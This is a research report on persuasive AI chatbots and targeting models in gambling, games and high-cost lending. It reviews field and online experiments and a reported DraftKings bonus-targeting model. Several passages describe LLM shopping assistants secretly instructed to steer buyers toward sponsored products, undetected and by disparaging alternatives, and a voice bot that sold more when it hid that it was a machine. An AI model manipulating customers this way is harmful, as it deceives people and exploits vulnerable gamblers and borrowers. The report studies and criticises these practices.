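# Persuasive conversational agents in gambling, video games and high-cost lending

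## How these markets make money and what a chatbot adds

A persuasive conversational agent is software that talks with people by text or voice and changes, by design or in effect, what they buy, bet or borrow. Gambling companies, video game makers and high-cost lenders have begun to use such agents with customers. Most newer agents run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. In all three markets, some customers are harmed by buying more, and in gambling at least, those customers provide a good deal of the revenue.

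Gambling has moved quickly onto phones. The US Supreme Court let states legalize sports betting in 2018, and by February 2024 thirty states and the District of Columbia had approved online sports betting (Sayre, 2024, *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked*, Wall Street Journal). Customers can use a betting app at any time of day, and the app records everything they do in it.

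### Problem gambling and how to spot it

Problem gambling is gambling that a person has trouble controlling and that damages their money, health or relationships. The clinical diagnosis, gambling disorder, is narrower and requires that a person has impaired control over gambling, gives it increasing priority, and keeps gambling or gambles more despite the consequences. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* (Pallesen, Fodstad and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide estimate that 8.7% of adults gamble in a risky way and 1.4% problematically.

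Researchers usually measure problem gambling by questionnaire. A common one is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which *The societal costs of problem gambling in Sweden* uses to sort people into non-problem, low-risk, moderate-risk and problem gamblers. The topics of its nine items include betting more than one can afford, needing larger bets, chasing losses (gambling more to win back lost money) and damage to health. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a person with a total of 8 or more is classed as a problem gambler. Estimates depend on the questionnaire. In a 2023 survey for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024), one questionnaire classed 1.8% of adults as problem gamblers and an older one classed 1.4%.

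Operators, the companies that offer gambling, rarely have questionnaire answers, so they look for markers of harm in customers' accounts and messages. These markers are behaviours that suggest problem gambling, such as a run of deposits on one evening or a cancelled withdrawal. In *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response*, a report for the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff (2025) found 65 different indicators across 68 studies. Payment behaviour had the strongest support. Contact started by the customer appears on several official lists but had little research behind it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect distress from a chat.

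Self-exclusion schemes let people bar themselves from gambling with one or all licensed operators for a set time. Pennsylvania's scheme covers every legal betting app in the state, for a year, five years or life. Kavita Fischer, the psychiatrist in Sayre's article, gambled away more than $400,000 in a year and struggled to get onto the list. She was blocked by an error message in January 2023, and in August the state turned her down over discrepancies in her details. "I have attempted to self-exclude now for the 4th time," she wrote before the state accepted her. In Connecticut, only 18% of adults knew that such schemes existed, according to *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey* (Volberg, 2024).

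A dark pattern is a design that uses deception, pressure or obstruction to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a site may let people open an account in a minute but hide the button for closing it. Legal definitions vary. High-cost credit is lending whose interest and fees run well above those on an ordinary bank loan, usually for small sums over short periods. It includes payday loans and app-based cash advances; the latter often charge subscription fees or fees for faster access to the money in place of stated interest. Gambling and expensive borrowing can occur in the same household. Fischer paid for bets with credit cards whose issuers treated gambling as a cash advance, at rates of up to 33%, and later took out a $243,000 home-equity loan to clear cards and personal loans.

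### A few customers, most of the money

Betting companies assign a personal host to heavy spenders, known as VIPs. At PointsBet, which Fanatics acquired in 2023, VIP sports bettors made up 0.5% of customers and generated more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reviewed. PointsBet also sorted its sports customers into types. A "Dave" was a man of 30 to 45 who earned at least $150,000 and bet on about 100 days a year, at an average of $500. A "Chad", whom the company wanted less, averaged under $20 a bet.

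Much of this concentration arises because an operator keeps a small share of every stake, so its revenue depends on how much each person stakes in total. That total has no fixed limit because people can bet their winnings again, and fast online slots allow dozens of bets a minute. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) covers 139,152 accounts from seven British operators over the year to June 2019. The operators kept 8.7% of stakes in betting and 4.2% in casino-style games and bingo. The 1% of accounts with the highest stakes produced 37.4% of revenue, the top 20% produced 89.2%, and the bottom half produced about 0.5%. Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in the year. At those margins, a person staking £70,000 would typically lose a few thousand pounds, in a country where the median household had £29,400 of disposable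 income.

Gambling depends more on its biggest customers than most trades do, though the difference is perhaps smaller than the raw figures suggest. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers brought in 67% of turnover. The PointsBet figure shows much greater concentration than the British one, and part of the gap may come from how the top customers were chosen. About a tenth of the British customers finished the year ahead, and other customers' losses paid for their winnings. If one ranks customers by losses, the heaviest losers therefore account for more than 100% of revenue, which is why Forrest and McHale ranked them by stakes. A VIP list based partly on losses would inflate the VIP share of revenue in the same way.

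None of these records can show who has a gambling problem, so researchers have to ask people, as they did in the Connecticut survey. The 1.8% of adults with problem gambling accounted for 21.5% of the spending that respondents reported on all legal gambling, and the 4.9% classed as at risk accounted for another 49.1%. Problem gamblers accounted for 51.0% of reported spending on sports betting, 36.6% in physical casinos, 21.4% in online casinos and 12.4% on the lottery.

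These figures are uncertain. Only 11.75% of the people invited took part. A rate of 1.8% among 5,259 respondents is roughly 95 people, and only some of those will have bet on sports, so the 51% figure rests on few answers. People are also bad at recalling what they lose. In an Australian study that Forrest and McHale describe, 514 customers of a betting site estimated their results for the previous thirty days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. These errors need not cancel out. According to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, a Norwegian study, heavy gamblers are probably harder to recruit and tend to understate their losses, which would make the Connecticut shares too low. The survey also covers only one state in one year, and Fiedler and colleagues (2019) found that the share varies greatly with the game and the jurisdiction.

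High spending and problem gambling only partly overlap. In a Finnish survey described in the review *Gambling consumption and harm*, 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending, and 29% of those top spenders had a gambling problem. So a company that targets its highest spenders will reach many people who are in control of their gambling and a large minority who are not, and it can't tell the two groups apart from revenue alone.

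Free-to-play video games have a similar structure, with no entry price and no obvious limit on what one player can spend. Lending differs because a loan has a fixed size and a borrower who never repays costs the lender money, so lenders prefer customers who pay the fees and borrow again. The evidence on harm from AI is weaker outside gambling. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* (Montag, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about social media and games, concluded that researchers still lacked solid evidence on how far AI-driven design causes addictive behaviour, partly because platforms keep their data closed.

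### From account data to a sale

A company turns what it knows about a customer into a sale in four steps: it collects account data, predicts behaviour, chooses an offer and delivers it.

Customer data is easy to collect online, where betting apps log how long each customer stays, what they bet on, how much they stake and how much they lose. Physical casinos have lagged, but cameras over the tables and betting chips with radio tags now let them track individual wagers too.

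Prediction means estimating what a customer will spend on the next visit, or how close they are to leaving. The same records can also be used to protect customers. Pallesen and colleagues cite work in which behaviour in the first seven days predicted later high-risk gambling.

To choose an offer, a company needs to know what the offer would change. The useful quantity is uplift:

uplift = expected spending with the offer − expected spending without it

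Suppose one customer would spend $200 without a bonus and $210 with one, while another would spend $50 without it and $120 with it. A model that ranks customers by uplift, the extra spending a bonus causes, would send the bonus to the second customer because it adds $70 to their spending and only $10 to the first customer's. The ranking doesn't show why the second customer responds so strongly, which may be because of enjoyment or trouble stopping. One gambling executive or analyst in the Massachusetts study described the commercial aim as finding the "sweet spot of deposit value that keeps the player depositing."

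Delivery has mostly meant an email, a phone notification, a suggested deposit amount on the screen, or a message from a human host.

Many of the AI uses that Ghaharian and colleagues catalogued already run without conversation. They interviewed eight experts in two focus groups and sorted the uses they heard about into 22 areas under four headings.

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operations and staff support | Drafting policies, writing code, producing slot machine graphics |
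| Customer relationships | Valuing players, estimating their response to offers, personalising campaigns |
| Player experience | Recommending games, setting coin sizes, prompting deposits, support chatbots |
| Compliance and risk | Flagging possible harm, checking identity, detecting money laundering |

Only one of the 22 uses in the inventory, the support chatbot, involves conversation with a customer. The experts described software taking over much of a casino host's work, but they meant calculating what a player is worth and what to offer. Talking bettors through a wager came up as a future use, although Ghaharian and colleagues found one company, Promptbet.ai, that already advertised it. The inventory dates from August 2025 and records what eight well-placed people had seen. Several of them had their own AI products to sell. It does not measure how common each use is, in Massachusetts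 or elsewhere.

### What conversation changes

A chatbot can replace only the final email and leave the first three steps as they are, which is a bigger change than it sounds.

A customer who is trying to cut down on gambling might delete a bonus offer sent by email, which ends the exchange. If a chatbot makes the offer, the customer can type "I'm trying to cut down", and the chatbot can respond by suggesting a smaller bet, reminding them that the bonus expires tonight, or linking to a helpline. The response depends on the company's instructions and the model's training, neither of which the customer sees.

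People also tell a chat partner things that deposit records don't contain, such as a divorce, a late wage or a plan to stop. Fischer emailed her human host that she was doing terribly and might quit. An operator can use such facts to tailor the next offer or to intervene. A chatbot can also adjust after every message, dropping an argument that didn't work and returning to one that got an answer, whereas a marketing team that tests two versions of an email has to wait for the results and learns mainly how customers respond on average.

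Chatbot conversations are hard for regulators to inspect. An advertisement is a single text that a regulator can check for misleading claims, but a chatbot may hold a million different conversations, and the troubling sentence may appear only when a customer has said something specific. Text chats leave transcripts, unlike unrecorded phone calls, but somebody has to demand them, sample them and know what to look for. Ghaharian and colleagues noted in 2025 that gambling operators had no regulatory duty to disclose that a chatbot ran on a general-purpose model, or to build in safeguards.

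All of this describes what dialogue makes possible. The experts in the Massachusetts study worried that chatbots could become "subtly predatory", and one expected bad actors to present a bet as if a friend were suggesting it. But the study did not measure any effect on people's gambling.

### Four kinds of agent

Support bots answer questions about accounts, rules and bookings. Operators load them with policies and training manuals. At the Golden Nugget, a voice assistant from the company PolyAI takes room reservations. A support bot may have no sales target, but when a customer asks it how to withdraw winnings, a bonus offered at that moment would keep the money in play.

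Sales bots are designed to get people to buy something, take out a loan or make a repayment. Their effect is the easiest to measure, because the company can count how many people agreed.

Customers ask betting and money assistants questions such as which bet to place or whether their money will last until payday. Promptbet.ai, for example, takes typed or spoken requests and returns betting options. This creates a conflict of interest, because the assistant sounds like an adviser but the company behind it often earns more when the customer bets or borrows.

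General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't belong to betting operators or lenders, but people can still ask them about bets and debts. In earlier work, Ghaharian's group found that two widely used models often failed to give appropriate or accurate answers about problem gambling in sports betting. By 2025, affiliates, marketers who earn money by sending customers to gambling sites, were already experimenting with ways to influence what chatbots recommend, as they had long done with search engines.

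### The question for regulators

It is unclear whether rules written for advertisements, web pages and credit decisions can govern personalised persuasion in dialogue. Advertising rules assume a message that someone can read in advance, web design rules assume a screen that an inspector can visit, and credit rules assume an identifiable moment when a lender says yes or no. A conversation may contain an advertisement, a design choice and the run-up to a loan without a clear border between them. The experts in Massachusetts disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that Britain's gambling regulator already has a mandate to protect vulnerable people, whether the operator uses AI or phones them. Another thought regulators lacked the technical knowledge and confidence to act. Both may be right, because a regulator's mandate can cover conversations that its staff don't know how to examine.

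## Experiments on selling and collecting loans by AI conversation

Several companies and research groups have measured whether automated conversation changes what people buy or repay. In field experiments, a company randomly assigns real customers to a bot, a person or no help, then measures how much they spend or repay. These experiments involve real spending but seldom come with transcripts. In online experiments, researchers pay volunteers to shop with a chatbot whose instructions the researchers wrote. The researchers record every word, but the volunteers have very little at stake.

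### A voice bot that offered loan renewals

The best-known field experiment predates LLMs. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A voice bot or a human employee, assigned at random, called each customer and offered to renew their loan. Of the six groups of customers, one spoke to proficient sales workers, one to inexperienced workers, and four to the bot. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the bot groups differed in when customers learned that the caller was a machine: never, at the start, after the conversation, or after the purchase.

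The bot that never disclosed that it was a bot was as effective as the proficient workers and four times as effective as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. This is a relative fall, so for every ten sales made without disclosure, the bot would have made about two with it.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also judged the bot less knowledgeable and empathetic. Since the same bot had matched good salespeople when customers didn't know it was a bot, Luo and colleagues attributed the fall in sales to prejudice against machines rather than poor selling. The result held after they accounted for people who didn't answer or hung up.

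The effect was smaller when disclosure came late and when the customer had earlier experience with AI. Late disclosure benefits the seller, because the customer learns that the caller is a bot only when this can no longer affect the decision. The finding about experience is a reason not to apply the 79.7% figure to 2026, when far more people are used to talking to software. The bot also reflected the technology of its time. The calls were highly structured, so the bot had to handle few unexpected responses, and human staff probably had little room to use their judgement.

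### Bots that collect debts

Automated callers have done worse when asking people to make a sacrifice, such as repaying an overdue loan. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, studied calls to people who were behind on payments to a Chinese online lender. Most of its loans cost 24% a year, the legal maximum. The data cover more than 22 million overdue debts from April 2021 onwards.

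The lender's bot spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily tell from a human one. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and usually asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the borrower's reply into one of seven types and picked a scripted answer. If the borrower was short of money, for example, it might suggest borrowing from family or friends. It also warned of late fees, a worse credit record and sometimes calls to the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues.

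In the randomised experiment, half of a sample of borrowers who were late for the second time heard only from human collectors. The other half heard from the bot on days 2 to 5 after the due date and from humans after that. Choi and colleagues compared how much of the overdue money the lender got back, giving less weight to money that arrived later:

recovery = present value of repayments so far ÷ amount overdue on day 2

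On day 2, the first day of calls, recovery was 9 percentage points lower in the bot group, and by day 5 it was 12 points lower. After humans took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and was about 0.7 points after a year.

One of the lender's rules allowed a longer comparison by leaving nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less with the bot permanently, while humans took over larger debts by day 6. Borrowers just below and just above 300 yuan should be alike in other ways, so a jump in repayment at that threshold shows the effect of leaving debts with the bot instead of handing them to humans. The bot's recovery was 9 points lower after a month and still about 5 points lower after a year.

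Some of the gap arose because human collectors made more calls. On day 2, they phoned each borrower 29% more often than the bot did, and in later days they were more likely to call relatives and colleagues. But the bot was already 8.8 points behind on day 2, when calls to a borrower's contacts were rare, and Choi and colleagues could attribute only about 1.7 of those points to the longer time between the bot's calls.

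The conversations differed more. On the first call that each borrower answered, the bot's conversations lasted 28 seconds on average, and human ones lasted about 31 seconds longer after an adjustment for the time of day. About 44% of borrowers promised the bot that they would pay, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human. People who had promised a human were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the same day than people who had promised the bot. The two kinds of promise aren't quite comparable, because human staff also counted promises to pay the next day, but that should have made same-day payment less likely after a promise to a human.

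Choi and colleagues suspect that a promise to a machine carries less moral weight, but they also allow that the bot may simply have been bad at handling complicated situations. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a bot within ten seconds as on a human, which counts against the idea that people just refuse to talk to machines. In the small-debt comparison, the long-run gap was widest among borrowers with low credit scores, who probably need persuading more than reminding.

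Early contact with the bot also had lasting effects. In the human group, 60% of borrowers missed their next monthly payment. The figure was 2.3 points higher among borrowers whom the bot had called first, and they were still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth payment. When humans made the calls, borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from a junior collector paid less at first and then caught up. But even junior collectors did much better than the bot, so a human as ineffective as the bot might have the same lasting effect.

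Several differences could explain why these results differ from those of the loan-renewal experiment. Renewing a loan on attractive terms is pleasant, while repaying one is costly and feels like a duty. Customers of the undisclosed sales bot didn't know it was a machine, while the collection bot's voice made this clear. Human collectors could also depart from their templates, and they earned more when they recovered more. The loan-renewal experiment varied what customers knew about the caller, and that alone changed sales sharply. Neither experiment varied the kind of request or how much freedom human staff had, so it's hard to say how much those matter.

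Both experiments measured success from the lender's side, so neither shows which borrowers ended up better off. A borrower who puts off a collector may keep money for rent but runs up late fees, and one who pays may have borrowed from a relative to do it.

Choi and colleagues cite another experiment that tested the choice of whom to call, not the call itself. A machine learning model picked the borrowers, and human collectors phoned them. Repayment was higher than when collection officers picked the borrowers.

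### Sales chatbots that run on LLMs

The lender upgraded its bot five times during the study, mainly to improve speech recognition, but the gap with humans stayed wide. All those versions relied on prepared answers. An LLM can respond to questions nobody anticipated, which is the main reason to expect different results from newer systems.

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report a field experiment at a large cross-border online retailer. In September and October 2023, 44,614 shoppers asked the retailer a question before buying. Two-thirds of them got an LLM chatbot, and the rest got an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. Sales were 16.3% higher in the chatbot group, mainly because more people bought, not because they spent more per order. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse.

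This is good evidence that a chatbot can raise sales, but weaker evidence of persuasion. Shoppers in the comparison group got no help, so some of the gain must come from answering questions such as whether a plug fits. Fang and colleagues say they can't separate information from persuasion, and the retailer did not release the transcripts. One member of the team worked for the retailer during the project and two consulted for it.

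A newer trial of a chatbot against human sales staff deserves little weight. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, an LLM sales agent, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. On the 20 sites that had human chat staff, 11.26% of people who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of people who chatted with staff. Javo introduced itself as an AI. The similar rates are only weak evidence that this disclosure no longer does much harm to sales, because the trial had no undisclosed version for comparison and different sorts of people may have opened the two chats.

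The results also call for caution because Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that operates Javo, and did not register the trial in advance. The largest shortfall that would still count as matching human staff is 10% in the design but 7% in the results. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with a general-purpose model in the same chat window, which would mean, oddly, that sites earned less per visitor with the general-purpose model than with no chatbot. The trial excluded sites that sell age-restricted products.

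*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools earlier experiments on persuasion more broadly and concludes that the evidence is insufficient to show an overall difference in how well LLMs and people persuade.

### Steering people towards one product

Online experiments can isolate persuasion by changing only the chatbot's instructions. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, conducted with 528 people in the United Kingdom in January 2024. Participants had ten minutes to discuss two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, with a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4, and then said which one they would buy. The researchers secretly told the assistant to favour one book for half of the participants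 and the other book for the rest, but not to lie.

About 36% of participants would have switched books if the assistant had pushed the other one. This is estimated by comparing the two groups, since nobody made the choice twice. In one conversation, for example, a participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels, which pointed towards *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant agreed, but asked whether it wasn't exciting to try something outside one's usual genres. When the participant said yes, the assistant used that openness as a reason to recommend *Norwegian Wood*.

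Afterwards, 39% of participants said they had not noticed any attempt to influence them, even though they had all been told in the instructions that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering had a somewhat weaker effect on those who noticed it, but they still tended to choose the book that the assistant favoured.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran an experiment in a setting closer to a real shop. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States, who each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book. A random fifth of the books counted as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude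 Opus 4.5. The detection score in the table is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had promoted. Those who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
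| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share who did, but instructing the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled it. Results did not differ significantly among the five models. The instructions, which customers can't see, therefore mattered much more than the chat format.

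Much of the persuasion seems to have worked by making the unsponsored books look worse. The chatbots added caveats to these books or described them flatly, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored one. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations that used these tactics more, although the researchers did not vary the tactics. The chatbots rarely made things up, so a rule against false claims would miss most of what they did.

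The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the "Sponsored" labels and the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result doesn't rule out an effect, because the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a cut of about 12 points to a slight rise, and the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the people who saw the warning and labels took a sponsored book.

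This result need not contradict the collapse in sales in 2019, because the two experiments disclosed different things. The voice bot disclosed that it was a machine, whereas participants in the book experiment already knew that, and the labels disclosed a commercial motive. The difference matters for laws that require a chatbot to identify itself, because a customer who knows that a speaker is software may still not know what the software is meant to achieve.

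Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers took this as a sign that persuasion had produced real conviction. But most people in every group preferred one dollar to a book that cost about seven, so they may not have cared much which book they had chosen, and weak preferences are easy to shift. When participants learned which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuading chatbot.

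Dialogue does seem to make a chatbot's attempts at persuasion more effective. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 76,977 British adults. Conversation with an LLM moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model in one test, and 52% more in another. Training or prompting the models to persuade made them more persuasive but made their claims less accurate.

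### Does it help to know the customer?

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation and found little benefit. They gave some models information about the participant, such as their starting opinion, their reasons for it, and their age, gender and party. On average, this moved opinions by only 0.43 percentage points more than conversations without personalisation, and no method of personalising added more than one point. For comparison, instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over just telling it to be persuasive.

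Other experiments have found larger or mixed benefits from personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short charity appeals by humans and by an LLM, some tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Readers could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. Tailored appeals did better in the second experiment (642 people) but not in the first (658), where appeals tailored to the wrong sort of reader did worse. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which readers rated personalised LLM messages as more persuasive than generic ones. In the book experiment, chatbots that tied sponsored books more closely to the shopper's tastes sold more of them, but this was only a correlation.

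Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "personalisation". In the political experiments, participants typed replies to every model, so even a model with no background information could adapt to what they said. The 0.43 points are the added gain from giving the model a profile, so they don't measure the effect of adapting within a conversation. The advantage of dialogue over a fixed message suggests that this may help.

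The profiles also differ from the data a betting company or lender holds. Someone's age and party are weak predictors of which argument about taxes will persuade them. A record of when a customer deposits money, which bonuses have worked and how they behave after a loss is a better predictor of their next purchase. None of these experiments gave an LLM that kind of record, so the political results don't show that account data adds little to a sales conversation.

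### From shoppers to gamblers and borrowers

None of these studies sampled gamblers. The evidence on borrowers is better because the loan-renewal and debt-collection experiments involved lenders' real customers, but those experiments used scripted bots. The LLM experiments recruited online shoppers, website visitors and paid survey participants.

The results probably apply best to the choice between similar bets. Someone who has already decided to put $20 on tonight's match and has dozens of options is much like a reader choosing a novel. A chatbot that praises one bet and adds caveats to the others could plausibly sway that person, which would cost them money if the promoted bets had worse odds.

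The book experiments were not designed to test whether a chatbot can make people bet more, or keep betting when they want to stop. Werner's participants had to name one of two books, and the persuading chatbots in the American experiment changed which book people picked without making them keener to own it. Fang and colleagues measured extra spending, but among shoppers who had come with a question about a product.

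The stakes were small, so it is hard to tell whether the effects would be larger or smaller when more money is involved. Werner and colleagues asked about a hypothetical purchase, and the charity experiments involved ten cents. People may resist more when they could lose hundreds of dollars, but a person with a gambling problem might respond to a prompt that others would ignore. Fang and colleagues found larger gains across the retailer's AI tools among newer, less active and lower-spending customers. That doesn't show that vulnerable people in general are easier to persuade, since heavy gamblers are usually very experienced customers.

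Average effects could also hide effects on the people at most risk, because a few heavy spenders bring in much of a betting company's revenue. A chatbot that influenced only those customers would hardly change the share of people who place a bet, but it could greatly increase those customers' losses and the company's revenue. A useful trial would have to report results for the heaviest spenders separately.

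There is little evidence on how long the effects last. In the loan-renewal experiment, customers answered within about a minute, and the book experiments each covered a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the change in political opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The debt-collection study followed borrowers for a year, but the lasting effect it found was damage from early contact with a bot. None of the LLM sales experiments followed people through months of regular conversation with the same agent, which a betting or lending app could offer. Persuasion to gamble may not need to last, because a customer can place and lose a bet within minutes of a prompt.

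A gambling operator could answer many of these questions by randomly giving some customers a chatbot and comparing deposits, losses and markers of harm. University researchers would have more difficulty, since an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a bot that urges problem gamblers to bet. They could more easily test a bot that encourages people to take a break, or get access to operators' own experiments.

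## DraftKings: a model that predicted losses and steered bonuses

Betting operators run tests on their own customers, and one of these tests has become public. On 19 September 2026 the New York Times reported that DraftKings, a large American betting company, had built a machine learning model that predicted how much online casino customers would lose after a promotion. DraftKings denies that it targeted anyone unfairly. The model chose who should get an offer but never talked to customers, so the case is evidence about targeting rather than dialogue.

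### What former employees described

The Times interviewed about 40 former employees and drew on internal research documents and messages, according to 方 (2026), in *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*. The model dates from 2023. According to *NYT*, Tupikova's (2026) summary of the investigation for the trade site iGaming Times, the model scored online casino players by how much DraftKings could expect them to lose for each promotion, and directed bonuses to those with the highest scores.

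Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes the Times at more length. Data scientists trained the model on historical records, and analyst Jayden Butts then tested it on real customers. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". In economics, elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to a change in price, and a bonus works rather like a price cut. DraftKings labelled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. Butts described the core question as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If the answer was yes, he said, the company would "open the floodgates."

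Using an average as the cut-off doesn't limit the losses that the company would encourage, because some customers will always score above it, even in a month when everyone is losing more than they can afford.

Two other former employees told the Times they had warned that such projects could exploit problem gamblers, and that the company told them not to add protections. DraftKings earns a third of its revenue from online casino games, although it can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

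Journalists drew these findings from documents and named witnesses, which makes them stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. They are not court or regulatory findings, though, and former employees may not know how DraftKings chooses customers for bonuses today.

### How to predict the extra loss

Butts's question is about uplift, with one addition. To know whether a bonus pays for itself, a company also has to subtract what the bonus costs:

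net gain = expected loss with the offer − expected loss without it − cost of the offer

"Loss" here means the customer's own money. DraftKings may have used a different equation, but a score for how customers respond to promotions has to approximate something like this one. Suppose the company is considering a $20 bonus for three invented customers:

| Customer | Expected loss without the bonus | Expected loss with it | Extra loss | Net gain to the company |
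|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plays now and then | $40 | $130 | $90 | $70 |
| B, plays heavily | $300 | $305 | $5 | −$15 |
| C, has stopped for a while | $0 | $60 | $60 | $40 |

The model picks A and C. It passes over B, who loses far more than either, because B would play about as much without the bonus. A company that ranked customers by their losses would instead have wasted $15 on B.

A customer can't both receive and not receive the same bonus in the same week, so analysts give it to a random group of customers and withhold it from a similar group. They train one model to predict losses among customers who got the bonus and another to predict losses among those who didn't. For each new customer, they run the account history through both models and subtract one prediction from the other to estimate how the bonus would affect losses.

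A model trained on historical records can give wrong estimates of a bonus's effect if the company did not send its past bonuses at random. For example, if staff mostly sent them to people who had just made a large deposit, the estimate would include losses that would have happened without the bonus. A test on live customers can reveal this error if it includes a comparison group that gets no bonuses.

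Forrest and McHale found that British operators kept 4.2% of stakes in casino-style games and bingo. At that margin, a customer who plays through a $20 bonus once loses about 84 cents on average. To lose an extra $90, A would have to stake roughly $2,100 more than usual. The company therefore profits mainly because A carries on after playing the bonus, betting the winnings again and depositing more.

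### Would the score find people who are losing control?

The model would plausibly give high scores to some people with impaired control over their gambling. Such a person may open the app for a free $20 and be unable to close it when the money runs out. If they then chase their losses, a small bonus leads to a large loss, which earns a high score. The model doesn't need any information about addiction to find these people, because their account history already contains the pattern.

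Customer C is the more worrying case. A person who has decided to stop gambling has an expected loss near zero, so the formula counts nearly everything they lose after a bonus as a gain from the bonus. It therefore rewards a company for interrupting a break. In a CBS News story that Defector also describes, a former employee alleged that FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, used customer data to target people who were taking a break and lure them back.

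But a high score can have innocent causes. Some people play at several casinos and go wherever the best bonus is that week. Their losses at DraftKings jump when it sends them a bonus, while their total losses hardly change. Others can afford to gamble more and enjoy it. People with the most severe problems may look like B, since they gamble every day whatever the company sends them. If the company used the model to ignore people like B, it could therefore be ignoring some who are in serious trouble, though it wouldn't be sending them bonuses.

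DraftKings could measure how much these groups overlap. It could ask a sample of customers to fill in a problem gambling questionnaire and compare the answers with their scores. A cheaper check would be to see whether high scorers later excluded themselves, cancelled withdrawals or asked for help more often than low scorers with similar spending. If they did, the company would have good reason to stop sending them offers. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to suspect that the model singled out problem gamblers, but the claim that it picked people because they would lose more is much better supported.

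### The harm model that DraftKings did not adopt

Another DraftKings team was building a model to predict which customers might become problem gamblers. One member, Jake Shannin, told the Times that even simple rules could do better than guessing who would need an intervention. He said the team was ready to present its model to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting was cancelled on the day. According to two former employees, the company also shelved two other attempts to build something similar. Landes, in *DraftKings Allegedly Used AI to Target Bonus Bets at Customers*, describes the tool as "never finished". By Shannin's account, the team had a model with results to show, but the company never adopted it.

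Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gambling officer, did not dispute that the company turned the idea down. She said its leaders made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling because "it wasn't evidence-based", and that the existing system was a better method.

This objection has some merit. "Better than guessing" is a low bar, and problem gambling is hard to predict when most customers don't have the problem. Suppose 500 of 10,000 customers are problem gamblers, and a model flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would flag 400 problem gamblers and 1,900 other people. About five in six of its warnings would be wrong, so closing all 2,300 accounts would be hard to defend.

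However, a company can respond to a warning more gently, for example by no longer sending bonuses to any of the 2,300 people. The 1,900 would lose very little. DraftKings' marketing model also relied on uncertain predictions about individuals. It only needed to be right on average to make money, and when it was wrong the company lost the price of a bonus. If account behaviour is good enough evidence for sending an offer, it's hard to see why it wouldn't be good enough for withholding one.

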